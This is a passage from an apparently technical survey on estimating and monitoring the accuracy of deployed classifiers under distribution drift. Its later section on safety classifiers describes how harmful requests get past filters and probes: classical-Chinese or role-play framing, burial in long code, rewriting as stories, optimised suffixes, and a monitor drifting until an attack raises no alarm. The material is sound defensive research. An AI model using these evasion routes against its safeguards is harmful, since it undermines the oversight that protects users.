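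1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference messages.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of reference messages above it equals that accuracy.
3. Keep the threshold fixed and report the share of current messages above it.

Take ten reference messages, far fewer than a team would use in practice:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
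| Was the model right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The model was right on seven of the ten, so the threshold must leave seven above it. Any value between 0.74 and 0.81 works, such as 0.80. Two messages are then on the wrong side, one at 0.92 that the model got wrong and one at 0.74 that it got right, but these two errors cancel.

Ten unlabeled current messages have confidences of 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.72, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Five are above 0.80, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. The other methods give quite different results. Mean confidence is 78.8%, down from 83.8% in the reference period.

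| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 78.8% | 79% |
| Difference of confidences | 70% − (83.8% − 78.8%) | 65% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 5 of 10 above 0.80 | 50% |

Garg and colleagues expect the thresholded estimate to be useful if the threshold transfers to the new data, meaning that the two kinds of error still cancel there. Suppose five of ten current messages are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50%. If the model is right on four of the five above and one of the five below, the estimate is correct. If it is right on four of the five in each group, its accuracy is 80% and the estimate is 30 points too low. The team can't tell these cases apart without labels.

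Like input monitors, all three methods miss concept drift that leaves the messages unchanged. They can also fail when the model is confidently wrong about something new. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2025) provides weak evidence of this from dated social media posts. The largest falls in accuracy and confidence were 23.4% and 13.1% during the pandemic, and 15.6% and 7.7% around the 2020 US election. The largest falls in each pair may not have occurred on the same days, but the figures suggest that subtracting the fall in confidence from the original accuracy could miss about half the fall in accuracy.

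### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting doesn't use confidence. It recalculates the reference accuracy as if the reference messages had arrived in today's proportions. Each labelled message gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{current}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

and the estimate is the weighted share of reference messages that the model got right. In the earlier two-topic example, where topic B grew from 10% to 40% of traffic, each message about B gets a weight of 4 and each message about A a weight of 2/3. The weighted accuracy is 78%, which is correct.

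Real messages can't be sorted cleanly into two topics, so the team has to estimate the weights, which it can do by training a domain classifier on equal numbers of old and new messages. If the classifier gives a reference message an 80% probability of being new, that message's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few messages then determine most of the result. The effective sample size is

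$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 100 reference messages about B and 900 about A, this is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 500 labels from current traffic. When the periods differ more, a few messages can have very large weights. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses similar ratios and keeps the underlying probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 for this reason.

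Importance weighting is valid if the shift is a covariate shift and the old data cover the new inputs. It can't help with a topic that is missing from the old data, because there are no messages on that topic to reweight.

### Following a gradual shift

Confidence and importance weights compare today's messages directly with the reference period. If the traffic has moved a long way in small steps, it may be easier to trace it back one step at a time. Koebler and colleagues do this with optimal transport, the matching that defines the Wasserstein distance. Applied to weekly messages, their method works as follows:

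1. Match this week's messages with last week's so that the total distance between matched messages is as small as possible. A message may be split among several matches.
2. Match last week's messages with those of the week before, and continue back to the labelled reference messages.
3. For each current message, average the labels of the reference messages at the end of its chain. This gives a probability for each label.
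4. Use these probabilities to calculate how likely the model's prediction is to be right, and average over all current messages.

If 70% of a message's chain ends at complaints and the classifier has called the message a complaint, the prediction counts as 70% right.

The method assumes that messages that are close together in consecutive weeks have similar correct labels. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs of week $i$ and the week before, and $L_i$ limits how quickly the correct labels change with distance, the estimate is wrong by at most

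$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The bound is ten times as large after ten equal steps as after one. The assumption allows the answer for some kind of input to reverse over many small steps, but not a sudden change of labelling policy.

Koebler and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and rotated the test images by 180° over 20 steps. Their estimate of accuracy was wrong by 10 points on average, compared with 48 to 52 points for the confidence methods and 63 for importance weighting. The advantage was much smaller on larger photographs with seven kinds of distortion, where their average error was 5.4 points against 6.6 for average thresholded confidence. On a simulated dataset of moving clusters, their method was wrong by about 29 points, so tracing the steps doesn't guarantee a usable estimate.

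They also tested a real shift, using American high-school yearbook portraits. They trained a network to classify students' gender on portraits from 1930 to 1934, then measured its accuracy on portraits from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. They suggest the drop occurred because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's from the 1930s. Only the step-by-step estimate tracked the drop. None of these tests used text.

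The method can also be used to decide when to collect more labels because its estimate has become unreliable. The standard deviation of a message's estimated correctness is 0.5 if its chain ends at an even mix of labels, and 0 if it ends at a single label. When the average standard deviation over all current inputs exceeds 0.1, the team labels the most uncertain inputs. An even mix for one message in five is enough to bring the average to 0.1.

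In simulations of 100 steps, this took 10 to 15 rounds of labelling, compared with 22 to 35 when the inputs to label were chosen at random. Both had errors of about 2 to 3 points. But each round required labels for half of the current data, so the method still needed many labels, though fewer than labelling everything.

Koebler and colleagues suggest checking the smoothness assumption by finding the closest two inputs with different correct labels for each pair of consecutive periods. If these inputs are very close together, the labels change too abruptly for the method. On the portraits, the resulting error bound had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual error. The check needs labels from both periods, so it can't justify the method while the labels are missing.

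### Groups whose accuracy falls

An overall figure can hide a failure in one group, as with the negative vaccine tweets. A fall of 26 points on 5% of messages lowers the average by only 1.3 points. Singh and colleagues developed a test called SHIFT, which looks for such groups without a list of candidates. It needs labelled data from both periods, so it can be used to explain a loss of performance but not to estimate one without labels.

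The team chooses the smallest group it cares about, such as 5% of the data, and the smallest drop in accuracy that matters, such as 5 points. SHIFT then splits the labelled data in two. It uses one part to learn which inputs had the largest drop, and the other to test whether accuracy on those inputs fell by more than that threshold. Using the same data for both would produce false alarms, because some group always looks bad by chance. SHIFT tests separately for accuracy lost to changes in the inputs and accuracy lost to changes in the answers, so it can find a different group for each.

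In one case study, researchers took a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Overall accuracy fell by 6.1%, but SHIFT found a group, making up 41.8% of patients, for whom it fell by 15.4%. The variable SHIFT highlighted most was the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals' systems had extracted differently. After they corrected this, the test for different inputs no longer found a significant fall in any group.

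Another model predicted whether people had public health insurance. It was trained in Nebraska, and when it was applied in Louisiana its accuracy fell by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a group of about half the population. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 69.2 to 73.0 but made it worse for another group. Updating it only for the affected group raised the AUC to 74.8, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

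SHIFT can also run on text embeddings. Singh and colleagues used it to compare a toxicity classifier's accuracy on comments that mentioned women with its accuracy on other comments. Accuracy was only 1.3% lower on the comments about women, but the test found a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, in which differences in the inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5%. In that subgroup, comments about women more often discussed politics, race and identity. The test found no evidence that the correct labels for similar comments differed (p = 0.83).

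All three cases compare places or groups of comments rather than periods, but the same calculation can compare two months of traffic. Most of the work is in labelling. Singh and colleagues recommend that the smallest group of interest contain at least 100 data points, so a team that cares about groups making up 5% of messages needs about 2,000 labelled messages from each period.

### Distance and performance in WildChat

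The methods described so far estimate accuracy directly. Many teams have only a distance between two samples of embeddings, and hope that a larger distance means a larger drop in performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested this relationship on real prompts in their LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*.

Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers use their data. The study kept the opening prompt and response of 479,000 conversations classified as English, and divided them in three ways:

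- **Time:** twelve equal parts in order of date, which the study calls months.
- **User group:** eight groups, defined by how early a user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. IP addresses stood in for users.
- **Region:** nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

For each test set, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned two copies of the same model on the same number of prompt-response pairs. They trained one copy on data from earlier months, another user group or another region. They trained the other, which they call the oracle, on data that included the test prompts' month, group or region, but not the test prompts themselves. For each of 100 test prompts, GPT-4o then judged which model's answer was better or declared a tie.

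The experiment covered 192 combinations of training and test data: 64 across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across regions. It repeated each combination with three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). The 27 shifted training sets produced 81 shifted models, and there were 57,600 comparisons in all.

They measured the shift between the training and test prompts with MAUVE, where a lower score means a larger difference. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. The table shows the shifted model's results, averaged over the three base models. The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.

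| What differs from the test data | MAUVE | Loses to oracle | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

As the time between the training months and the test month grew, the measured distance between them increased (MAUVE fell) and the older model lost more often. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0–3 lost 53% of its comparisons on month 7 and won 30%.

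But the relationship does not hold from one row of the table to another. The measured shift was smaller between user groups than across time, yet the shifted model lost twice as often. The other three measures in the study, based on word overlap, perplexity and how typical each prompt was of the training data, also showed a smaller shift between user groups. A team that had learned from its own history that a MAUVE of 0.6 was harmless would have greatly underestimated the drop in performance on a new group of users.

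Part of the difference comes from the design. In the comparison over time, the two models' training periods overlap. If the older model is trained on months 0–2 and the oracle on months 0–5, half of the oracle's training prompts come from months the older model was also trained on, and only about a sixth come from the test month. In the comparison between user groups, the training data don't overlap, and all of the oracle's data come from the group it is tested on. The oracle's advantage is therefore bound to be smaller in the comparison over time, and the table can't show whether a change of users does more harm than the passing of a year.

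The study's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, combines all three axes. For time alone, the loss rate is 44%. These rates count lost comparisons, however small the difference in quality, so a 73% loss rate does not mean that performance fell by 73%. Two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so the effect of time is modest.

The results for users and regions are extreme enough to need explanation. Leaving out ties, the shifted models lost about 98% of comparisons between user groups. The rate hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 4 points, although MAUVE varied widely between pairs of groups. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent variations on one template, so an oracle could have trained on prompts almost identical to the test prompts. They measured the distance between random samples but did not report how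 often a model loses to another trained on a random sample of the same data. They also did not report repeating the comparisons with the answers in reverse order, a common check for position bias in a judge. Without these controls, it is hard to know how much of the 87% reflects a real loss of quality.

Response quality may also confound the effect of time. The training responses came from various OpenAI models, so if later months contained more answers from better models, the oracle may have learned from better answers as well as newer prompts.

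The prompts did change between periods. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs chosen to show the contrast, and the later prompts tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format, while the earlier ones were more casual. Some of the measured shift between regions may come from a failure of the language filter, since one of their examples from Paris is in French.

### When the closest text does the most damage

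Detectors of AI-written text face natural drift because companies keep releasing new language models. A detector trained on one model's writing soon has to recognise another's. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tests whether text further from the training data is harder to detect.

They trained five detectors to distinguish human answers from ChatGPT's, then tested them on answers by five other language models. To measure distance, they encoded the texts with DeBERTa, reduced the embeddings to 64 dimensions, and computed the Wasserstein-2 distance between each new model's answers and ChatGPT's, treating both as normal distributions. The table shows the fall in AUC for three of the detectors. A negative number means the detector did better on the new model's text, and a dash marks a combination they do not list.

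| New text generator | Distance from ChatGPT | BERT | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.033 | 0.080 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.050 | 0.085 | −0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.023 | 0.053 | −0.045 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | −0.003 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.93 | 0.006 | – | −0.026 |

For BERT and DistilBERT, the two closest generators caused the largest falls in AUC. Across all five detectors, the Spearman rank correlation between distance and fall in AUC was −0.369 (p = 0.070). A useful drift measure would give a positive correlation.

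The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. The p-value treats the 25 combinations of detector and generator as independent, but there are only five different distances, each reused for every detector. DeBERTa shows the opposite pattern, with its largest improvement on the closest generator listed. Baidya and colleagues also report the Fréchet distance as a cross-check, but for normal distributions it gives no information beyond Wasserstein-2, and the correlation is identical. On a second dataset, one of the three measures reached significance (−0.443, p = 0.027), but this was one of six tests on the same small set of generators.

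The expected positive relationship failed because the distance measures how far the new model's writing is from ChatGPT's, while a detector makes mistakes when AI text looks human. A new model can write very differently from ChatGPT and still be easy to recognise, if its style is even further from human writing. A smaller shift towards human writing can cause more errors. The larger shift is the harmless kind that Panda and colleagues described, the smaller one is harmful, and a distance that ignores the decision boundary can't tell them apart.

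The kind of text affected at least one detector's performance more than the generator did. DeBERTa was trained on mixed questions, and its AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on Reddit explanations, whichever model had written them.

### What a small random sample of labels adds

A team can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling a few current messages chosen at random. The share of them that the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its current accuracy, whatever kind of drift has occurred. Its margin of error depends on the number of labels $n$. For an accuracy of $p$, the 95% margin is about

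$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 labels and an accuracy of 78%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. With 400 labels, it is about 4 points. If the reference accuracy is known to be 87%, about 125 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 78%. Detecting a fall to 85% with the same probability takes about 2,300 labels.

Labels also help identify the kind of shift. In the example where the classifier began to flag 38% of messages, label shift implied that complaints now made up 40% of traffic, while covariate shift implied about 19%. In a random sample of 100 messages, the team should find around 40 complaints under label shift and 19 under covariate shift, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The implied accuracies of 86% and 78% are much harder to tell apart with the same labels.

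The team has to choose which messages to label at random, or with known probabilities that it can correct for. If it labels only messages with low-confidence predictions, or only those that customers dispute, the measured accuracy will probably be far too low.

The team doesn't have to discard its label-free estimate. It can use the labelled sample to correct it:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{mean confidence on all messages} + (\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence on labelled messages})$$

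Suppose the model's mean confidence is 88% over all the week's messages. On a random sample of 100 labelled messages, its mean confidence is 87% and it gets 78 right. The corrected accuracy estimate is 88% + (78% − 87%) = 79%. Zhang and colleagues' risk monitor corrects the bias from its synthetic labels in the same way. The correction makes the estimate more precise when confidence predicts well which answers are right. Otherwise, the accuracy on the labelled sample alone may be a better estimate.

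A small random sample gives imprecise estimates for rare classes. If complaints make up 10% of traffic, 100 random messages contain about ten of them, and a recall of 80% measured on ten complaints has a standard error of about 13 points. Labelling extra flagged messages gives a better estimate of what share of flags are correct, but missed complaints are among the unflagged messages, and only about one in 40 of those is a complaint in the original traffic.

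Annotators also need the current labelling policy. If they work from last year's guidelines, the sample will miss any change in policy since then.

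## Safety classifiers when their traffic changes

A safety classifier takes a prompt sent to a deployed language model, or a prompt and its response, and scores how likely the content is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the message or sends it to a reviewer. Some classifiers are separate models, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that add very little computation because they use hidden states the main model has already computed.

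Harmful prompts are usually rare, so even a low error rate on harmless ones can make most flags wrong. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 11,000 flags, of which only about one in 11 is correct.

A safety classifier's traffic changes as new topics, users and languages appear, and deployers sometimes rewrite their policy on what counts as harmful. Traffic also changes because some people adapt to the classifier by rewording blocked requests until they pass. These reworded requests concentrate where the classifier is weakest, so a small number can cause a large share of its errors.

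### New threats that old benchmarks miss

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, put into production on 30 March 2026. From April to June, the company had to update it for 15 new threats. Some hid familiar requests in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Others, such as requests for help with gambling, had new content and looked like ordinary messages. The table gives F1 scores for the harmful class on six of the threats.

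| New threat | March version | Version retrained for this threat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 |

The March version caught only 43% of the harmful messages on gambling. On role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful messages but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

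The March version and the last version averaged 85.3 and 86.8 on six public benchmarks, but 58.3 and 97.9 on the new threats, so the public benchmarks would have shown almost none of the difference. These are the company's own figures. It selected threats that had got past the classifier, so the figures don't show how far accuracy fell across all its traffic.

Sangfor's update system starts from at least 30 examples of a threat, generates about 4,000 training examples, and retrains the classifier on everything collected so far. This takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for a manual update. It worked for 14 of 15 threats, failing only on an attack in a language that the data-generating models handle poorly.

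### Probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

Google DeepMind found a different weakness in probes it built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states for short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

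| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
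| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe scores every token and averages the results, so a 100-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which makes the length of the surrounding code matter much less. But the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some group of tokens will score high by chance. One variant caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

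Training on long prompts also solved the problem but took 22 times as much compute. Neither solution covers every kind of new traffic. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

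Probes also lose accuracy on kinds of attack absent from their training data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC on datasets left out of training. To reduce this loss, they added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the message, then read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Across nine left-out datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 for Gemma 4, but only 0.6 for Qwen 3.5.

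Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", but an instruction to read the message carefully cut the AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63. The datasets differ in source and format as well as type of attack, so performance may drop more between them than it would for a deployed probe from one month to the next.

### Monitoring the classifier's scores

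The simplest way to monitor a safety classifier is to track its scores, which it already computes for every message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any score $s$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the share of reference messages that score at most $s$, and $F_w(s)$ the share of the latest $w$ messages that do. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

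$$D = \max_s \lvert F_w(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s) \rvert$$

If 95% of reference messages score at most 0.5, but only 70% of the latest 100 do, $D$ is at least 0.25.

Leong tested the monitor on four classifiers: two small ones based on the encoder DeBERTa (called DeBERTa and Text-Moderation), and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. There were five kinds:

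- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English that borrows from other languages
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool DeBERTa

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 tests. Leong set each alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts. The monitor passed a test only if it raised an alarm after the change and none on a parallel stream without a change. It passed 86.8% of the tests. It never missed a change completely, and all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the parallel stream.

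With a window of 100, the monitor took an average of 39.7 inputs to detect a change, but the delay varied with both the classifier and the kind of change. On paraphrases, it took 28 inputs with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while on optimised suffixes it took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A team therefore can't assume that a delay measured on one classifier applies to another. A betting test was no faster overall. In a smaller set of tests where both methods used the same reference scores, it took 35.7 inputs on average, against 27.5 for KS.

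These delays are short partly because the traffic changed abruptly from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. If nearly every new prompt scores higher than nearly every reference prompt, $D$ grows by about 0.01 with each new prompt in a window of 100, so around 30 prompts can cross a threshold of 0.3. When Leong simulated smaller, lasting changes, the KS monitor detected 80% of them only once harmful prompts made up 20% of traffic. A CUSUM chart could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 inputs.

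The tests also don't measure loss of accuracy. A classifier that recognises the new prompts as harmful gives them high scores, which triggers the alarm, so a fast alarm can mean that the classifier is working well. A team would be more worried about harmful prompts that score as low as harmless ones, but they barely change $D$.

Some of the five changes did not quite match their names. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts, so the monitor reacted to the harmless text around it. The jailbreak test, which Leong calls "temporal", had no split by date. The study is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one.

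Leong calibrated the DeBERTa monitor on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture of harmless prompts that included general chat, code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. DeBERTa had classified 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and the scores of the rest, all below 0.5, were also unusually distributed. On mixed traffic, the CUSUM chart had a false alarm rate of 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

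### Abstaining after an alarm

After an alarm, a team may want the classifier to stop deciding the cases it can no longer judge reliably. Conformal abstention does this by giving each message a set of plausible labels:

1. Collect labelled calibration messages. For each one, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the value $q$ that about 90% of these numbers do not exceed.
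3. For a new message, keep every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least $1-q$.
4. Act if exactly one label remains. Otherwise abstain, for example by sending the message to a reviewer.

Suppose $q = 0.7$, so the system keeps a label only if its probability is at least 30%. If a message has a 10% probability of being harmful, the system keeps only the label "harmless" and lets the message through. If that probability is 45%, the system keeps both labels, so it abstains.

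If new messages are exchangeable with the calibration messages, the method guarantees that its prediction set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. On paraphrased harmful prompts, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%.

Under covariate shift, importance weights (density ratios) can in theory restore coverage. Leong estimated them with a domain classifier, a logistic regression that separates calibration embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. This raised DeBERTa's coverage on paraphrases to 78.5%.

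For the other three classifiers, weighting had essentially no effect because every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. There were only 300 calibration messages, and the embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so the regression could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration message almost no chance of being new. The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, made this failure look like a success because equal weights gave it the highest possible value, 300.

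A control experiment on Text-Moderation showed that such a separation can result from high dimensionality alone. Leong randomly split unchanged messages into two groups and trained the same regression to tell them apart. The regression reached 94% accuracy on its training data but an AUC of only 0.53 on held-out messages, which is close to chance.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with PCA prevented the collapse. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did.

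The higher coverage doesn't show that the classifiers made better decisions. Reweighting changes only $q$, so coverage can rise only if the sets get larger. A system that always keeps both labels has 100% coverage but never makes a decision. Leong did not measure the size of the sets or how often the system abstained. The change in traffic was also not a pure covariate shift, because all the calibration messages were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. The calibration data therefore contained no examples of how the classifier errs on harmful messages.

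*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures the downside of abstaining on a different task, in which a system must recognise requests outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of the system's answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the density ratios are all 1 and reweighting has no effect.

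### Estimating whether each decision is correct

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead monitor the probability that each of the classifier's decisions is wrong. Their method, RCV, fits two probes to the classifier's hidden states, using examples labelled under the deployer's own policy. One probe estimates the chance that a message the classifier marked safe is harmful, and the other estimates the chance that a message it marked unsafe is harmless. RCV reverses the decision if the estimated chance of a mistake is above 50%.

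Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons. The table shows the results for three classifiers on two datasets of prompts and responses. GPT-5-Nano supplied the policy labels. The third column shows how many harmful items RCV caught that the classifier had missed, and the last column compares the decisions with human labels that the probes had not used.

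| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with policy labels | Missed items caught | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
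| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

Agreement with the human labels fell in two cases. GPT-5-Nano agreed with those labels on only 92% to 93% of items, and the probes learn its mistakes along with its policy. A classifier that already agrees with the human labels more often than GPT-5-Nano does can therefore get worse. WildGuard's starting agreement on WildGuardMix is unusually high partly because its developers had trained it on some of that data.

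The same estimates provide a drift signal without new labels. Suppose a classifier marks 900 messages as safe, with an average estimated error of 4%, and 100 as unsafe, with an average of 10%. The expected number of wrong decisions is 36 + 10 = 46 in 1,000. This figure is correct only while the probes remain calibrated, and drift can make them miscalibrated. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor instead counts decisions whose estimated chance of being correct is below 95%, and separately those below 50%, and raises an alarm when either count stays above its normal rate. It tracks safe and unsafe decisions separately, so the alarm also suggests which kind of mistake has increased.

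To test the monitor, researchers added harmful material to WildGuardMix traffic that Llama Guard was classifying. The material came from ten categories left out of the probes' training, and its share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median alarm came about 7,300 items into the rise, when added material made up 11.5% of the traffic. The monitor also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without added material.

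An alarm starts a repair process:

1. Label 300 items from the current mixture and refit the probes, leaving the classifier unchanged.
2. Test the new probes on another 300 labelled items.
3. Accept them if the share of harmful items caught is no more than five points below its level before the drift, and the share of harmless items blocked no more than five points above.
4. Otherwise add 300 more labels and try again, up to four attempts in all. If every attempt fails, fine-tune the classifier.

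This process accepted new probes in 79 of 100 cases and used a median of 600 labels across all 100. But the new probes caught more harmful items than the old ones in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Some of the old probes may therefore have been good enough to pass the same test. With 300 test items, the measured share of harmful items caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so a repair could also pass or fail by chance.

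Sandoval and Topcu tried the final step, fine-tuning, on one of the failed cases. It raised the classifier's detection rate for harmful items by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five runs the classifier then blocked too many harmless ones. Refitting the probes as well corrected this. However, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard on a larger test set, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

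Repeated repairs can weaken the monitor. In five further experiments, each accepted repair added the latest attack to the traffic the monitor treated as normal. Two of the five ended with a new category that raised no alarm. In one of these, attacks already made up 54% of the "normal" traffic. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so it is unknown whether the new category had done harm.

### What each monitor can detect

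A score monitor and a correctness monitor respond to different changes:

| Change in traffic | Score monitor | Correctness monitor |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful messages that the classifier recognises | Alarm | Alarm only if the probes doubt the decisions |
| Harmful messages with the same low scores as harmless ones | No alarm | Alarm if their hidden states resemble those of past mistakes |
| Harmless messages with unusual scores | False alarm | Alarm only if the probes doubt the decisions |
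| New policy, same messages | No alarm | No alarm |

The best evidence for the second row comes from Sandoval and Topcu's tests of probes that used only the classifier's score. With Llama Guard on PKU-SafeRLHF, these probes caught 22% of the harmful items the classifier had missed, while probes that used its hidden states caught 70%. The classifier had confidently labeled many of the missed items safe, so its scores gave little sign of a mistake.

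This advantage was much less clear in drift detection. A KS monitor on the scores also raised an alarm in all 100 runs with added material. Its alarms came slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but it gave no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. The correctness monitor's earlier alarms could reflect a more sensitive threshold. A monitor based on average thresholded confidence gave false alarms in all 90 unchanged runs, where the share of low-confidence items was 7.3%, compared with 6.1% in its calibration data.

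Correctness estimates seem most useful for repairing decisions, if the deployer can read the classifier's hidden states. The categories in these tests came from the same dataset as the normal traffic and arrived on a fixed schedule. Sandoval and Topcu did not test naturally occurring drift.

Sangfor uses a third signal, a message's distance from the classifier's training data. It measures the average cosine distance from each message's embedding to its ten nearest training messages, keeps the messages above a threshold, and sends clusters of at least 30 to its security staff, who decide whether each cluster is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise. This could find a new topic even if the classifier's scores look normal, but the company still learns of most new categories from its customers. A competing system, AdaptiveGuard, retrains only when its detector finds unusual inputs. In Ming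 and colleagues' tests, the detector never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, so AdaptiveGuard did not adapt to either.

All these monitors also depend on the models behind them staying the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* found that, even if the traffic is stable, updating an embedding model can break a classifier built on it while the classifier's confidence stays high.

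## Detecting changes in the model itself

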